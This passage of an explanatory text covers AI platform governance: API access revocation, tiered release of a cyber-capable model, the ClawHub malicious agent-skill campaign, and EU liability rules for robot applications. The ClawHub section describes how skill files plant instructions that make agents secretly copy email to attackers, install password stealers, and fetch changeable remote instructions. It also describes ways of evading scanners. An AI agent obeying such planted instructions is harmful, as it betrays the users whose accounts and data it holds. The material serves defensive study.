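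After OpenAI cut off his access, he still had the rifle, the motors and the rest of the software. He had used the model mostly to turn speech into aiming instructions, and he could have replaced it. Whisper, which OpenAI published in September 2022, turns speech into text, and anyone can run it without an account. A downloadable language model could then translate the text into commands for the motors.

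### Why an API owner can withdraw access

An application that uses an API sends each user's request to the model owner's server along with a key, a secret code linked to the developer's account. The server checks the key, runs the model and returns the answer. If the owner cancels the key, the next request fails. The developer has no copy of the model to run instead, so the owner can stop the application from working without the developer's consent.

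A developer who downloads a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can use the model on their own computer without contacting the publisher. The publisher may delete the original file, change the licence or sue, but every existing copy still works. People can also weaken the model's safeguards with extra training and share the altered version. For these reasons, OpenAI said in 2020 that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is open.

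A company that offers a model through an API can see the traffic, and can add a filter or replace a faulty model for every customer in a day. A company that publishes a model's weights usually learns of misuse from victims, journalists or researchers, and can only offer an improved version, which someone misusing the original has no reason to install.

Withdrawing access has limits even with an API. A banned developer may open another account under a false name, use someone else's key, or move to another company. Text, code and images the model has already produced stay in circulation. The platform's owner can also act only after it finds out about the misuse, which in the teddy bear case required an outside group. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that in some cases no amount of prevention can completely eliminate unintended harm.

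OpenAI's power to cut off a developer also means that many devices can fail together, as with Boston Dynamics' power to disable its robots. Suspending a toy company's account may silence every toy that depends on it, and a mistaken suspension could stop a company's 10,000 robots at once.

Model updates raise a similar problem, because a change that helps most applications may break a carefully tested one. In 2023 OpenAI let developers stay on a fixed version of its new model, but guaranteed to support that version for only three months. A safety inspector who needed six months to test a robot would have finished after the guarantee expired.

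### GPT-6 Astra and access in tiers

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited both who could use the model and what the model would do. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. A limited set of organisations got access first, on 3 September. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow over the next few days.

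The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers has the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen that group and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Unlike GPT-2's staged release, which permanently gave everyone a larger model at each stage, this approach lets OpenAI offer Astra's ordinary uses to the public, withhold its most dangerous ones, and remove any tester who abuses their access.

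Such tiers are a response to dual use. A security team and a criminal look for the same flaws, so a filter often cannot tell them apart from the request alone, and checking who is asking provides more information.

A smaller group also reduces the chance of misuse. If one person in 100,000 would use the full capabilities for a serious attack, 10 million users would include about 100 such people, while a group of 1,000 testers would have about a 1% chance of including even one. Vetting the testers would lower that chance further. The restriction could still fail if someone stole a tester's account or found a way around the filter in the public version, and millions of people could exploit a single weakness in that filter.

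Restricting access also limits what OpenAI can learn. Trusted testers can reveal Astra's capabilities and help defenders prepare for them, but they are unlikely to show what criminals would try, because OpenAI chose them for their good intentions.

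## ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for AI agents

ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, started with hardly any entry requirements, unlike OpenAI's app directory. In early 2026, attackers uploaded more than a thousand malicious skills to ClawHub.

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is open-source software that runs on its user's own computer. It can run commands, change files and send data over the internet, and many users also connect it to their office and social media accounts. Unless the user confines OpenClaw to a restricted environment, a malicious skill can reach almost everything on the machine, according to *From Automation to Infection* (2026) by VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software.

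### Why a text file can be dangerous

A skill's text file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description of when to use the skill, followed by the instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a skill described as extracting text from PDF files, with instructions for the agent to run a script that does so.

The agent first reads only a skill's name and description. If these seem to match the user's request, it loads the full instructions and runs any scripts they call for. The code in those scripts normally never reaches the language model, so the model cannot detect problems in it.

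A skill's instructions can do harm without any code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an attacker, without asking the user or mentioning it. The agent already had access to the mailbox, so the attacker didn't need to break into anything. Writing such an instruction takes about as much expertise as writing a fraudulent email.

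The usual defence against malicious text is to separate instructions from data. An agent reading a web page, for example, can treat the text as information and ignore any instructions in it. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that this fails for skills because a skill consists of instructions the user wants the agent to follow, and a malicious instruction sits among many legitimate ones.

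Permissions don't help much either. A skill's permissions field lists tools that the agent may use without asking first, but unlike a phone's permissions, it doesn't forbid any others. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that 770 of the 6,061 marketplace listings with readable headers used the field, and that 59% of those 770 understated what the skill could do.

### The campaign of early 2026

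At launch, a developer could publish on ClawHub with only a skill file and an account at least a week old on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. Three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

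The security company Koi Security disclosed the attack on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. It had audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Bitdefender's early estimate was about 17%, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. By 5 February Antiy had traced 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to a single account. Antiy's count is higher than Koi's partly because it is later and covers ClawHub's whole history, including skills already removed.

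Most of the malicious skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and assistants for Google's office software. Some had names that misspelled "ClawHub". The documentation was often 500 to 700 lines long, and Antiy suspects that the attackers used AI to write it. It typically told users that they had to install a helper program for the skill to work, and that program was the malware. Other skills gave the attacker remote control of the computer or secretly copied files. One weather assistant fetched the weather but also stole the file in which OpenClaw kept the keys to its user's paid AI services.

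On Macs, the supposed helper was often Atomic Stealer, a known program that steals saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and the keys developers use to log in to servers. Antiy argues that technically experienced people were easier to fool than usual because they were used to complicated installations.

Antivirus software was of little use against the skills themselves. When VirusTotal examined a typical one, called Yahoo Finance, no antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained almost no code. The danger was in the instructions, and an AI model that read them did recognise it.

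Nobody appears to have published a count of victims. On 5 February, 60 malicious skills from one account were still available and had been downloaded a total of 14,285 times. Some of those downloads may not have led to a theft, and others may have been fake, since Li and colleagues report that the attackers inflated download counts to make their skills rank higher.

### Why the measurements differ

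Published figures for the share of bad skills range from about 0.1% to 46.8%. The studies covered different marketplaces at different times, and many measured something other than malicious skills.

Koi measured its 12% figure when the marketplace was small and under attack. Attackers had just added several hundred skills to a catalogue of fewer than 3,000. The same 341 skills would have made up only 0.35% of a catalogue of 98,380.

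Liu and colleagues examined that larger catalogue in January 2026. Its 98,380 skills came from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that list skills stored on GitHub. The team searched them for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates, then ran each candidate in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords as bait. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously, and called a skill malicious only if it behaved harmfully and the harm looked intentional. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the catalogue, and the marketplaces removed them all.

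The true rate is probably higher. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. If that holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the total rises to about 235 skills, or 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates contained code that waits for a trigger that did not occur during the test. If all of those were malicious too, the rate would be about 4%, but this is probably far too high, because harmless programs also wait for triggers.

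Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, looking for malicious instructions rather than malicious code. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and agreed that 131 were malicious. They classed another 80 as tools for attacking other people's systems, which security professionals also use, and could not agree on 121. On ClawHub, they confirmed 48 malicious skills out of 30,228, also about 0.16%. The catalogue was by then more than ten times larger than when Koi audited it, so this scan must have come well after the February clean-up.

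The best-known high figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from the same two marketplaces as the 98,380. The study's software flagged 26.1% as having at least one vulnerability. The term covers deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, such as access to more files than a task requires. A skill that installs a software library without specifying the version would count. In a test on skills that people had labelled, 86.7% of the software's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates held for the whole sample, false alarms and missed skills would nearly cancel out, and the corrected figure would be about 27%.

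*Agent Skills in the Wild* also reports that 5.2% of skills had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". That wording looks too strong, because the later sandbox tests confirmed malice in only 3.7% of the candidates with suspicious patterns. The 26.1% figure is still useful, since careless mistakes matter too, but it doesn't measure how likely a skill's developer is to be malicious.

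The highest figures come from the marketplaces' own scanners. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub used VirusTotal and a scanner based on a language model, Skills.sh combined several companies' scanners, and SkillsDirectory applied more than 50 fixed rules. The differences between these rates therefore reflect differences in the scanners as well as in the skills.

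The scanners also disagree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33. The team then took 2,887 cases that two tools had flagged and compared each skill with the rest of its software project. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of skills that scanners had already flagged, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub. An attacker could also get a malicious skill past this comparison by building a respectable-looking project around it.

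| Source | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills, during the attack | about 12% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 on two other marketplaces | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill and by reviewers | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 on three marketplaces | Malicious instructions confirmed by reviewers | 0.10% |
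| Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 on two marketplaces | Any vulnerability, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Catalogues of three marketplaces | Alarms from the marketplaces' scanners | 6% to 46.8% |

A reasonable working estimate for the share of malicious skills in a marketplace that is not under attack is 0.2%, though the true share could be several times higher.

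### A scanner that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, 0.2% of which are malicious, and a scanner that correctly classifies 95% of the malicious skills and 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the marketplace | 200 | 99,800 |
| Flagged by the scanner | 190 | 4,990 |
| Passed by the scanner | 10 | 94,810 |

The scanner raises 5,180 alarms, and only 190 of them, fewer than 4%, are correct. Harmless skills are so much more common that the 5% flagged by mistake far outnumber the 95% of malicious skills that are caught. If the marketplace blocks everything flagged, it shuts out almost 5,000 harmless skills. If one full-time reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, the work takes more than 21 weeks. If the marketplace only displays a warning, users will soon learn that the warnings are nearly always wrong.

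The same scanner's alarms are correct much more often during an attack. On Koi's 2,857 skills, it would have flagged about 324 malicious ones and 126 harmless ones, so 72% of its alarms would have been correct. A marketplace that judged its scanner by such a week would overestimate how many of its later alarms would be correct.

Requiring two scanners to agree before flagging a skill would reduce false alarms if their errors were independent. With each scanner still right 95% of the time, only about 250 harmless skills would trigger both, and 42% of the joint alarms would be correct. However, the number of malicious skills that got through would rise from 10 to about 20.

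Real scanners can catch far fewer than 95% of malicious skills. On a sample of 65 malicious skills, Etteib and colleagues found that SkillSpector caught 20% and Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 15%. The sample is small, and it came from skills that the researchers' own scan had flagged, which puts the other scanners at a disadvantage.

### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw's community removed malicious skills by hand and published a security notice on 3 February. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, also let users report skills, and ClawHub would automatically hide any skill that three users reported. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient. One person with three accounts could use the feature to hide a competitor's harmless skill.

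Later in February, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of those flagged as malicious. Its scanners labelled nearly half the catalogue suspicious, so blocking every suspicious skill would hardly have been practical.

Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for stock-market traders and installed password-stealing software on Macs, using much the same trick as the February campaign. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill hid its malicious instructions in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, which apparently made the file too large for the scanners to process. Another security company publicly identified this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

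The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice but sent users through links that earned its developer a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to create apparent demand for a new token, so the operator could sell at a profit. A scanner that looks for password theft or hidden programs could easily miss both.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. On 1 June ClawHub announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42's count of five doesn't show how many malicious skills the screening missed in total. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to publicise failures.

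Screening can also miss harmful instructions because a skill can fetch its instructions from a website each time it runs. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files were harmless but which sent agents to a web page they controlled, and they changed the page after the skill passed review. Li and colleagues report that Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents and that no scanner flagged the skill. Li and colleagues also found that about one in eight of 142,836 published skills relied on an outside source of instructions that could change. Amazon's reviewers had the same problem with voice applications that ran on the developers' own servers.

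Removing a skill from a marketplace leaves installed copies in place. In July 2026 a malicious skill on Skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million recorded installations. The platforms hosting it took it down within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' computers. The skill format has no way to remove installed copies remotely, as a phone's app store can.

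Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 listings, 2,362 from ClawHub and 3,947 from skillsmp. An AI model read every file, and the researchers ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment. They flagged 5.4% as malicious or suspicious. This is far above the confirmed rates, partly because a model made the judgments and partly because about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools. A repeat scan of 89 listings gave the same verdict only 84% of the time.

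According to the marketplaces' own documentation, skillsmp scanned skills when a user installed them, while ClawHub did not require a review before publication. Other accounts describe screening or review at ClawHub, so the difference may have been smaller in practice. On a slightly broader measure of threat, the rate was 3.6% on ClawHub and 6.6% on skillsmp.

The comparison can't show whether ClawHub's reforms made a difference. Pandey and colleagues chose listings by downloads on ClawHub and by GitHub stars on skillsmp, and left out both the most popular and the unused ones. ClawHub's rate was 6.3% when they had covered 862 listings and fell to 3.6% when they added more. They see no effect of the publication rules in the figures and decline to rank the marketplaces. A better test would apply one method to the same marketplace before and after it changed its rules. ClawHub changed its rules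 in February 2026, but nobody seems to have run such a test there.

A skill can be unsafe even if its developer means no harm. Of the listings that could do the most damage if something went wrong, 1,306 were judged benign and 315 were flagged. Better screening for malice would not affect the benign group.

### Two accounts, 90% of the malicious skills

Antiy's count shows how few accounts were behind the ClawHub campaign.

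| Account | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 677 | 57% |
| Second largest | 390 | 33% |
| Third largest | 60 | 5% |
| Nine others together | 57 | 5% |

A single actor produced 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and each of the 85 imitated a different brand. The true concentration may be higher, since one person can hold several accounts. Antiy says it has not yet worked out how the twelve accounts were connected.

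If ClawHub had limited each new account to five skills until it had built up a record, the twelve accounts could have published only 44 malicious skills instead of 1,184. The attackers would presumably have responded by opening more accounts, and would have needed 237 to publish the same number. Opening that many would have been tedious but not hard, because a GitHub account is free and the only other requirement was a week's wait. If ClawHub had also required proof of identity for each account, the attackers would have needed 237 real, stolen or bought identities. A publishing limit and an identity check therefore work much better together than separately. Li and colleagues note that no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so ClawHub could not have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

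A marketplace can also catch mass campaigns without asking developers for identity documents. The 85 brand-imitating skills all shared the same 26 lines of text, so a program that compared new submissions could have found them easily. Etteib and colleagues linked five groups of skills with supposedly independent authors because each group used the same servers. Such comparisons would let honest volunteers stay anonymous, which critics of Google's registration rule say it prevents. Attackers can vary their text and change servers, but this takes more work than copying a template.

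A marketplace should ban a publisher only after someone has confirmed that one of its skills is malicious, not merely because scanners flag many of them. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) studied 26,502 skills published on ClawHub up to 18 March 2026. The platform's own signals marked more than 30% of them as suspicious or malicious. Many of the accounts with the most flagged skills belonged to companies or organisations that meant no harm. They had simply published a lot of skills, often ones that run code or automate work.

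The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of harm. The 60 skills still available on 5 February had 14,285 downloads in total, while the one on Skills.sh had about 120 times as many installations. Attackers can inflate either number, however. A limit on new accounts would do little against someone who puts all their effort into a single convincing skill.

An identity check would also not stop an attacker who takes over a skill from its original publisher. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed, and one of the skills had 2,032 downloads. ClawHub is less exposed to this attack because it stores skills itself, whereas Skills.sh fetches a skill from GitHub each time somebody installs it.

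## European law on who answers for an application built on someone else's platform

Banning a developer, as ClawHub did, doesn't compensate anyone the developer has harmed. Four European Union laws that matter for robot applications cover who must make a product safe before it goes on sale and who pays if it injures someone. Most of the relevant rules start to apply between September 2026 and August 2028.

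Suppose a ten-person firm in Lisbon sells an application that lets a humanoid robot help people out of bed. A Chinese company makes the robot and offers the application in its store. An AI model run by an American company interprets the camera images and decides when the person is steady enough for the robot to let go. The robot and the application go on sale in late 2028. A few months later, one of the robots lets go of an 82-year-old woman in Lyon too soon. She falls and breaks her hip, and her losses come to €200,000.

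| Law | What it decides in this case | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Who must show that the AI is safe, if the product is a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Who must show that the robot is safe as a machine | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Who must fix and report security flaws | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest |
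| Product Liability Directive | Who compensates the woman | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Machine or medical device?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves most of its safety duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under other EU safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 August 2028. Duties for a separate list of sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition, start on 2 December 2027.

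The Lisbon firm could not avoid these duties by calling its application a convenience. Under the amended Act, AI used only for assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health and safety.

The Omnibus also exempted high-risk AI in machines from all but a few of the AI Act's articles. Article 25, which determines when a downstream firm takes over a provider's duties, no longer applies to it, but still applies to high-risk AI in medical devices. The firm's duties therefore depend on whether its product is a medical device, which depends mainly on the purpose the firm declares. EU law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to compensate for a disability, among other purposes. An application sold to help disabled people stand up probably qualifies, but one that makes the robot do the same thing might not if it is sold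 as a "morning routine assistant".

### The AI Act's rule for downstream firms

If the product is a high-risk medical device, Article 25 applies. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, a company takes on the provider's duties if it

- puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system,
- substantially modifies such a system, or
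- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third case fits the Lisbon firm, which used general-purpose AI to lift patients. The firm would have to manage the risks, document the system, run a quality management process and have the system assessed. If the robot's maker had sold the application under its own brand, the maker would be the provider instead.

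The original provider is no longer responsible as provider of that system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Without this help, a ten-person firm would have few ways to find out how often the American model misjudges whether someone is steady.

However, the duty to help does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and a cautious provider's lawyer will include one. The Lisbon firm could still rely on another paragraph of Article 25, which requires it and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access it needs. But a supplier that does not want this obligation can refuse the firm as a customer.

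The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and a firm that retrains such a model may become the provider of a new one. The Act doesn't specify when this happens. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, describes a test based on one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the American company trained its model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, it used 21.6 million chip-hours, and the threshold would be 7.2 million. The Lisbon firm might use about 40 chip-hours to train the model further on eight chips for an afternoon.

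The test keeps small firms from having to document a model they did not build. But it measures how much extra training a firm does, not how dangerous the result is, and even a little extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. A firm that stays below the threshold still has its duties for the bed-lifting system as a whole.

In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE.

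The starting date could also discourage developers from improving their applications. If the firm had sold its first copy before 2 August 2028, it could have kept selling the same version without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changed the design.

### The Machinery Regulation

The main EU law for machines that are not medical devices is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers software that performs a safety function. It also treats a robot as a complete machine even if the robot still lacks the software for its specific application, so a manufacturer can't avoid its duties by leaving others to add that software.

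Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine or the part affected. A purely digital change can be substantial, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the risk requires certain additional protective measures, such as measures to keep the machine stable.

If the Chinese company sold its robot for carrying boxes, the Lisbon firm has probably made a substantial modification, because a robot that leans over a bed and bears part of a person's weight may well need extra measures to stop it toppling. If the Chinese company advertised the robot as a household helper and put the application in its store, it arguably planned for this use and remains responsible. Robot makers therefore have a reason to define their products' purpose narrowly, even while inviting developers to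 extend it.

The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, these must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 25, so the Lisbon firm may have a weaker right to information from its suppliers if its product is a machine than if it is a medical device, even though the danger to the woman is the same.

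### Security flaws and updates

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, including software sold separately, but excludes medical devices. A manufacturer must normally fix security flaws for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours.

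The robot's maker and the Lisbon firm would each be responsible for their own product. If a flaw in the application let strangers move the robot's arms, the firm would have to report and fix it. The reporting rule may be especially useful against correlated failure, because authorities could warn other companies that use the same component before those companies are attacked. But the rule would not have helped the woman in Lyon, because no attacker caused her fall.

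### Who pays for the broken hip

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It takes effect on 9 December 2026, according to *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law. Products placed on the market before then remain under the 1985 rules.

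Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server. The Lisbon firm is therefore the application's manufacturer, and the American company is the model's. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A robot that lifts frail people will presumably have to meet a high standard. The firm could not escape liability by printing a warning that the robot might let go early.

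| Company | When it has to pay |
|---|---|
| Lisbon firm | The application was defective |
| Robot's maker | The robot was defective, or the maker authorised or consented to an application that made it so |
| Model's owner | The model was defective and made the application unsafe, unless the owner proves that the application's design was to blame |
| Company that imported the robot into the EU | The robot's maker is liable |

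Whether the robot's maker consented to the application could decide the case. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making an outside connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit something. Offering the application in its own store looks much more like consent. One of the directive's examples is a television presented as including a video application that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television's manufacturer and the application's developer are both liable for defects in the application.

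A platform owner that reviews and approves applications may therefore take on more liability than one that lets robot owners install anything. This could discourage vetting, but the effect is limited because the robot itself still has to be safe. If a robot lets any application make it drop a person it is holding, a court might find the robot defective even though its maker never approved the application.

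The woman can claim the full €200,000 from any liable company. If the Lisbon firm has only €30,000, she can recover everything from the robot's importer, which can then try to get some of it back from the firm. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses. Robot makers could use such agreements to attract developers without leaving victims unpaid.

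None of these companies can use a contract to limit what it owes the woman, and EU countries can't pass laws that limit it either. Calo's proposal to shield the makers of open robots from lawsuits would therefore conflict with the directive.

### Proving what went wrong

The woman normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her fall. This would be very hard without the robot's records, so the directive lets the court order a company to hand over relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

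If the technology is still too complicated for her to prove her case after the company has disclosed its evidence, she only needs to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused the fall. She doesn't have to explain how the AI model works. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

Easier proof also affects how companies design robots. In the earlier example of the $10 safety device, leaving it out cost the manufacturer an expected $5 per robot if one injured person in ten could win in court. If four in ten could win, the expected cost would be $20, so fitting the device would be cheaper.

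A company can still avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove this defence for certain products. It may also pay less if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the defect came from software or updates under its control.

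This last rule matters when someone changes the AI model. Suppose the American company updates its model, and robots in 3,000 homes start letting go too early. If 60 people suffer injuries like the woman's before anyone stops the application, their losses would total €12 million. Once one victim has proved the defect, a court may treat other products from the same series as defective without separate proof. The directive doesn't cap what a company may owe or require it to carry insurance. The Lisbon firm would go bankrupt, and the victims would depend on the robot's importer and the American company for compensation. EU countries may choose to set up funds for victims who can't recover their losses from anyone.

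### Free and open-source software

The Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes code for controlling a robot's grip and the Lisbon firm builds it into its application, the firm, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the code. A developer loses the exemption by charging for the software, or by supplying it in return for personal data used for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

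The AI Act exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose AI models, from the requirement to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. A high-risk system must meet the high-risk duties even if it is free and open source. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts non-commercial open-source software and sets lighter rules for foundations that support projects used in commercial products. The Machinery Regulation has no special rule for open-source software.

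These exemptions protect projects such as ArduPilot, whose volunteers could not afford to insure every drone that runs their code. But the exemptions also leave some victims without a claim under the directive. If the woman's son had installed a volunteer's free application on her robot, no company would have sold the application, and the robot's maker would not have consented to its installation merely by leaving the robot open to outside software. Unless the robot itself was defective, she would have to rely on national law, which might require her to prove that the volunteer or her son was negligent.

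### Cases the laws handle badly

#### Uses that nobody declared

Suppose the firm sold its application for healthy adults, and the woman's family used it for her. The AI Act's duties depend heavily on the purpose the provider declares, so perhaps nobody had to assess whether the robot could lift a frail person safely. Under the Liability Directive, all reasonably foreseeable uses count, including misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances. The firm might therefore have to pay for an accident in a use it never had to test. That gives it a reason to test anyway, but only if it anticipates the use.

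#### Applications from outside the EU

Suppose instead that a developer in Brazil sells the application on its own website. The AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the Act is harder to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the EU.

For products from outside the EU, the Liability Directive lets a victim claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can claim from a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. A downloaded application may have no importer, and it needs no company to store or ship it. An online store that only connects buyers with developers is liable only if it led an average consumer to believe that the store itself,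 or a trader under its control, supplied the application, and then fails to identify a responsible company within a month. The woman could easily be left with a claim against a Brazilian firm that never responds.

#### Two applications together

Suppose a second application reduces the power of the robot's motors at night to save electricity, and does so while the robot is holding the woman. Each application works properly on its own. The directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the product. This helps if the combination was predictable, but a large store has too many pairs of applications for anyone to foresee them all.

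The claimant would also find it harder to prove which product was defective. If only one of the three products (the two applications and the robot) is defective, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance for each is one in three. A court that takes "likely" to mean more likely than not could not presume that any of them was defective. Her best claim is probably against the robot's maker, because a robot should not let one application cut the power while another is holding a person.

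#### Deliberate misuse

A carer who uses the robot to hold the woman down against her will may face criminal charges, and she could sue him. The Lisbon firm would owe her compensation only if its application was also defective, for example because it had no limit on force. In that case, the carer's actions would not reduce what the firm owed her. But the directive's examples of foreseeable misuse are misuse by children and by people who lose concentration, so a court might not expect the firm to design against deliberate cruelty.

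From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers that keep control of their system, for instance by offering it through a website, may have to monitor and report misuse. A similar rule could require makers of robot applications to prevent foreseeable uses of them to restrain or stalk people. It would go further than the proposed American laws on armed robots.

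### The cost to small developers

Software companies object that rules like these fall hardest on small developers, because many of the costs do not depend on sales. If assessment and documentation cost €150,000, a firm with 500 customers has to recover €300 from each, while a firm with 50,000 needs only €3. The Lisbon firm might give up its application and leave the market to the robot's maker. Users would then lose part of the benefit of an open platform.

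Consumer groups reply that sparing the developer from liability leaves more of the cost of an injury with the injured person, who knows least about the product and could do least to make it safer. A small firm's application can also cause injuries as serious as those caused by a large firm's.

The reply is stronger for liability than for paperwork. A careful firm may have to buy insurance but pays little in compensation, whereas it has to document its system whether or not anyone gets hurt. The EU partly accepted the objection in its 2026 amendments, where it acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected and let small and medium-sized companies use simplified documentation. The Commission must also help companies avoid repeating the same assessments under several laws. Legislators could reduce the burden further by requiring robot makers to give developers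 standard test results, so that 100 small firms don't each have to measure how the same robot behaves when it loses its balance.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Liability Directive. State law governs most claims over defective products, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A woman injured in the same way in Ohio could sue the companies, but she might first have to argue that the application was a product. Federal safety rules could still apply before the sale. The Food and Drug Administration classifies powered patient lifts as medical devices, so it would probably also regulate a robot sold for lifting patients.

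China has concentrated on technical standards. Its 2026 standards framework for humanoid robots covers components, complete robots, applications, safety and ethics. Such standards can specify how to test a robot that lifts people, but they do not determine who must compensate someone it injures. Under China's Civil Code, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from either the producer or the seller. The Code does not specify whether an application downloaded from a robot store is a product.

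## When early public deployment reduces uncertainty and when it adds to it

A robot's maker has to decide how many people should use it while nobody yet knows how it fails, long before liability law determines who pays for any injury it causes.

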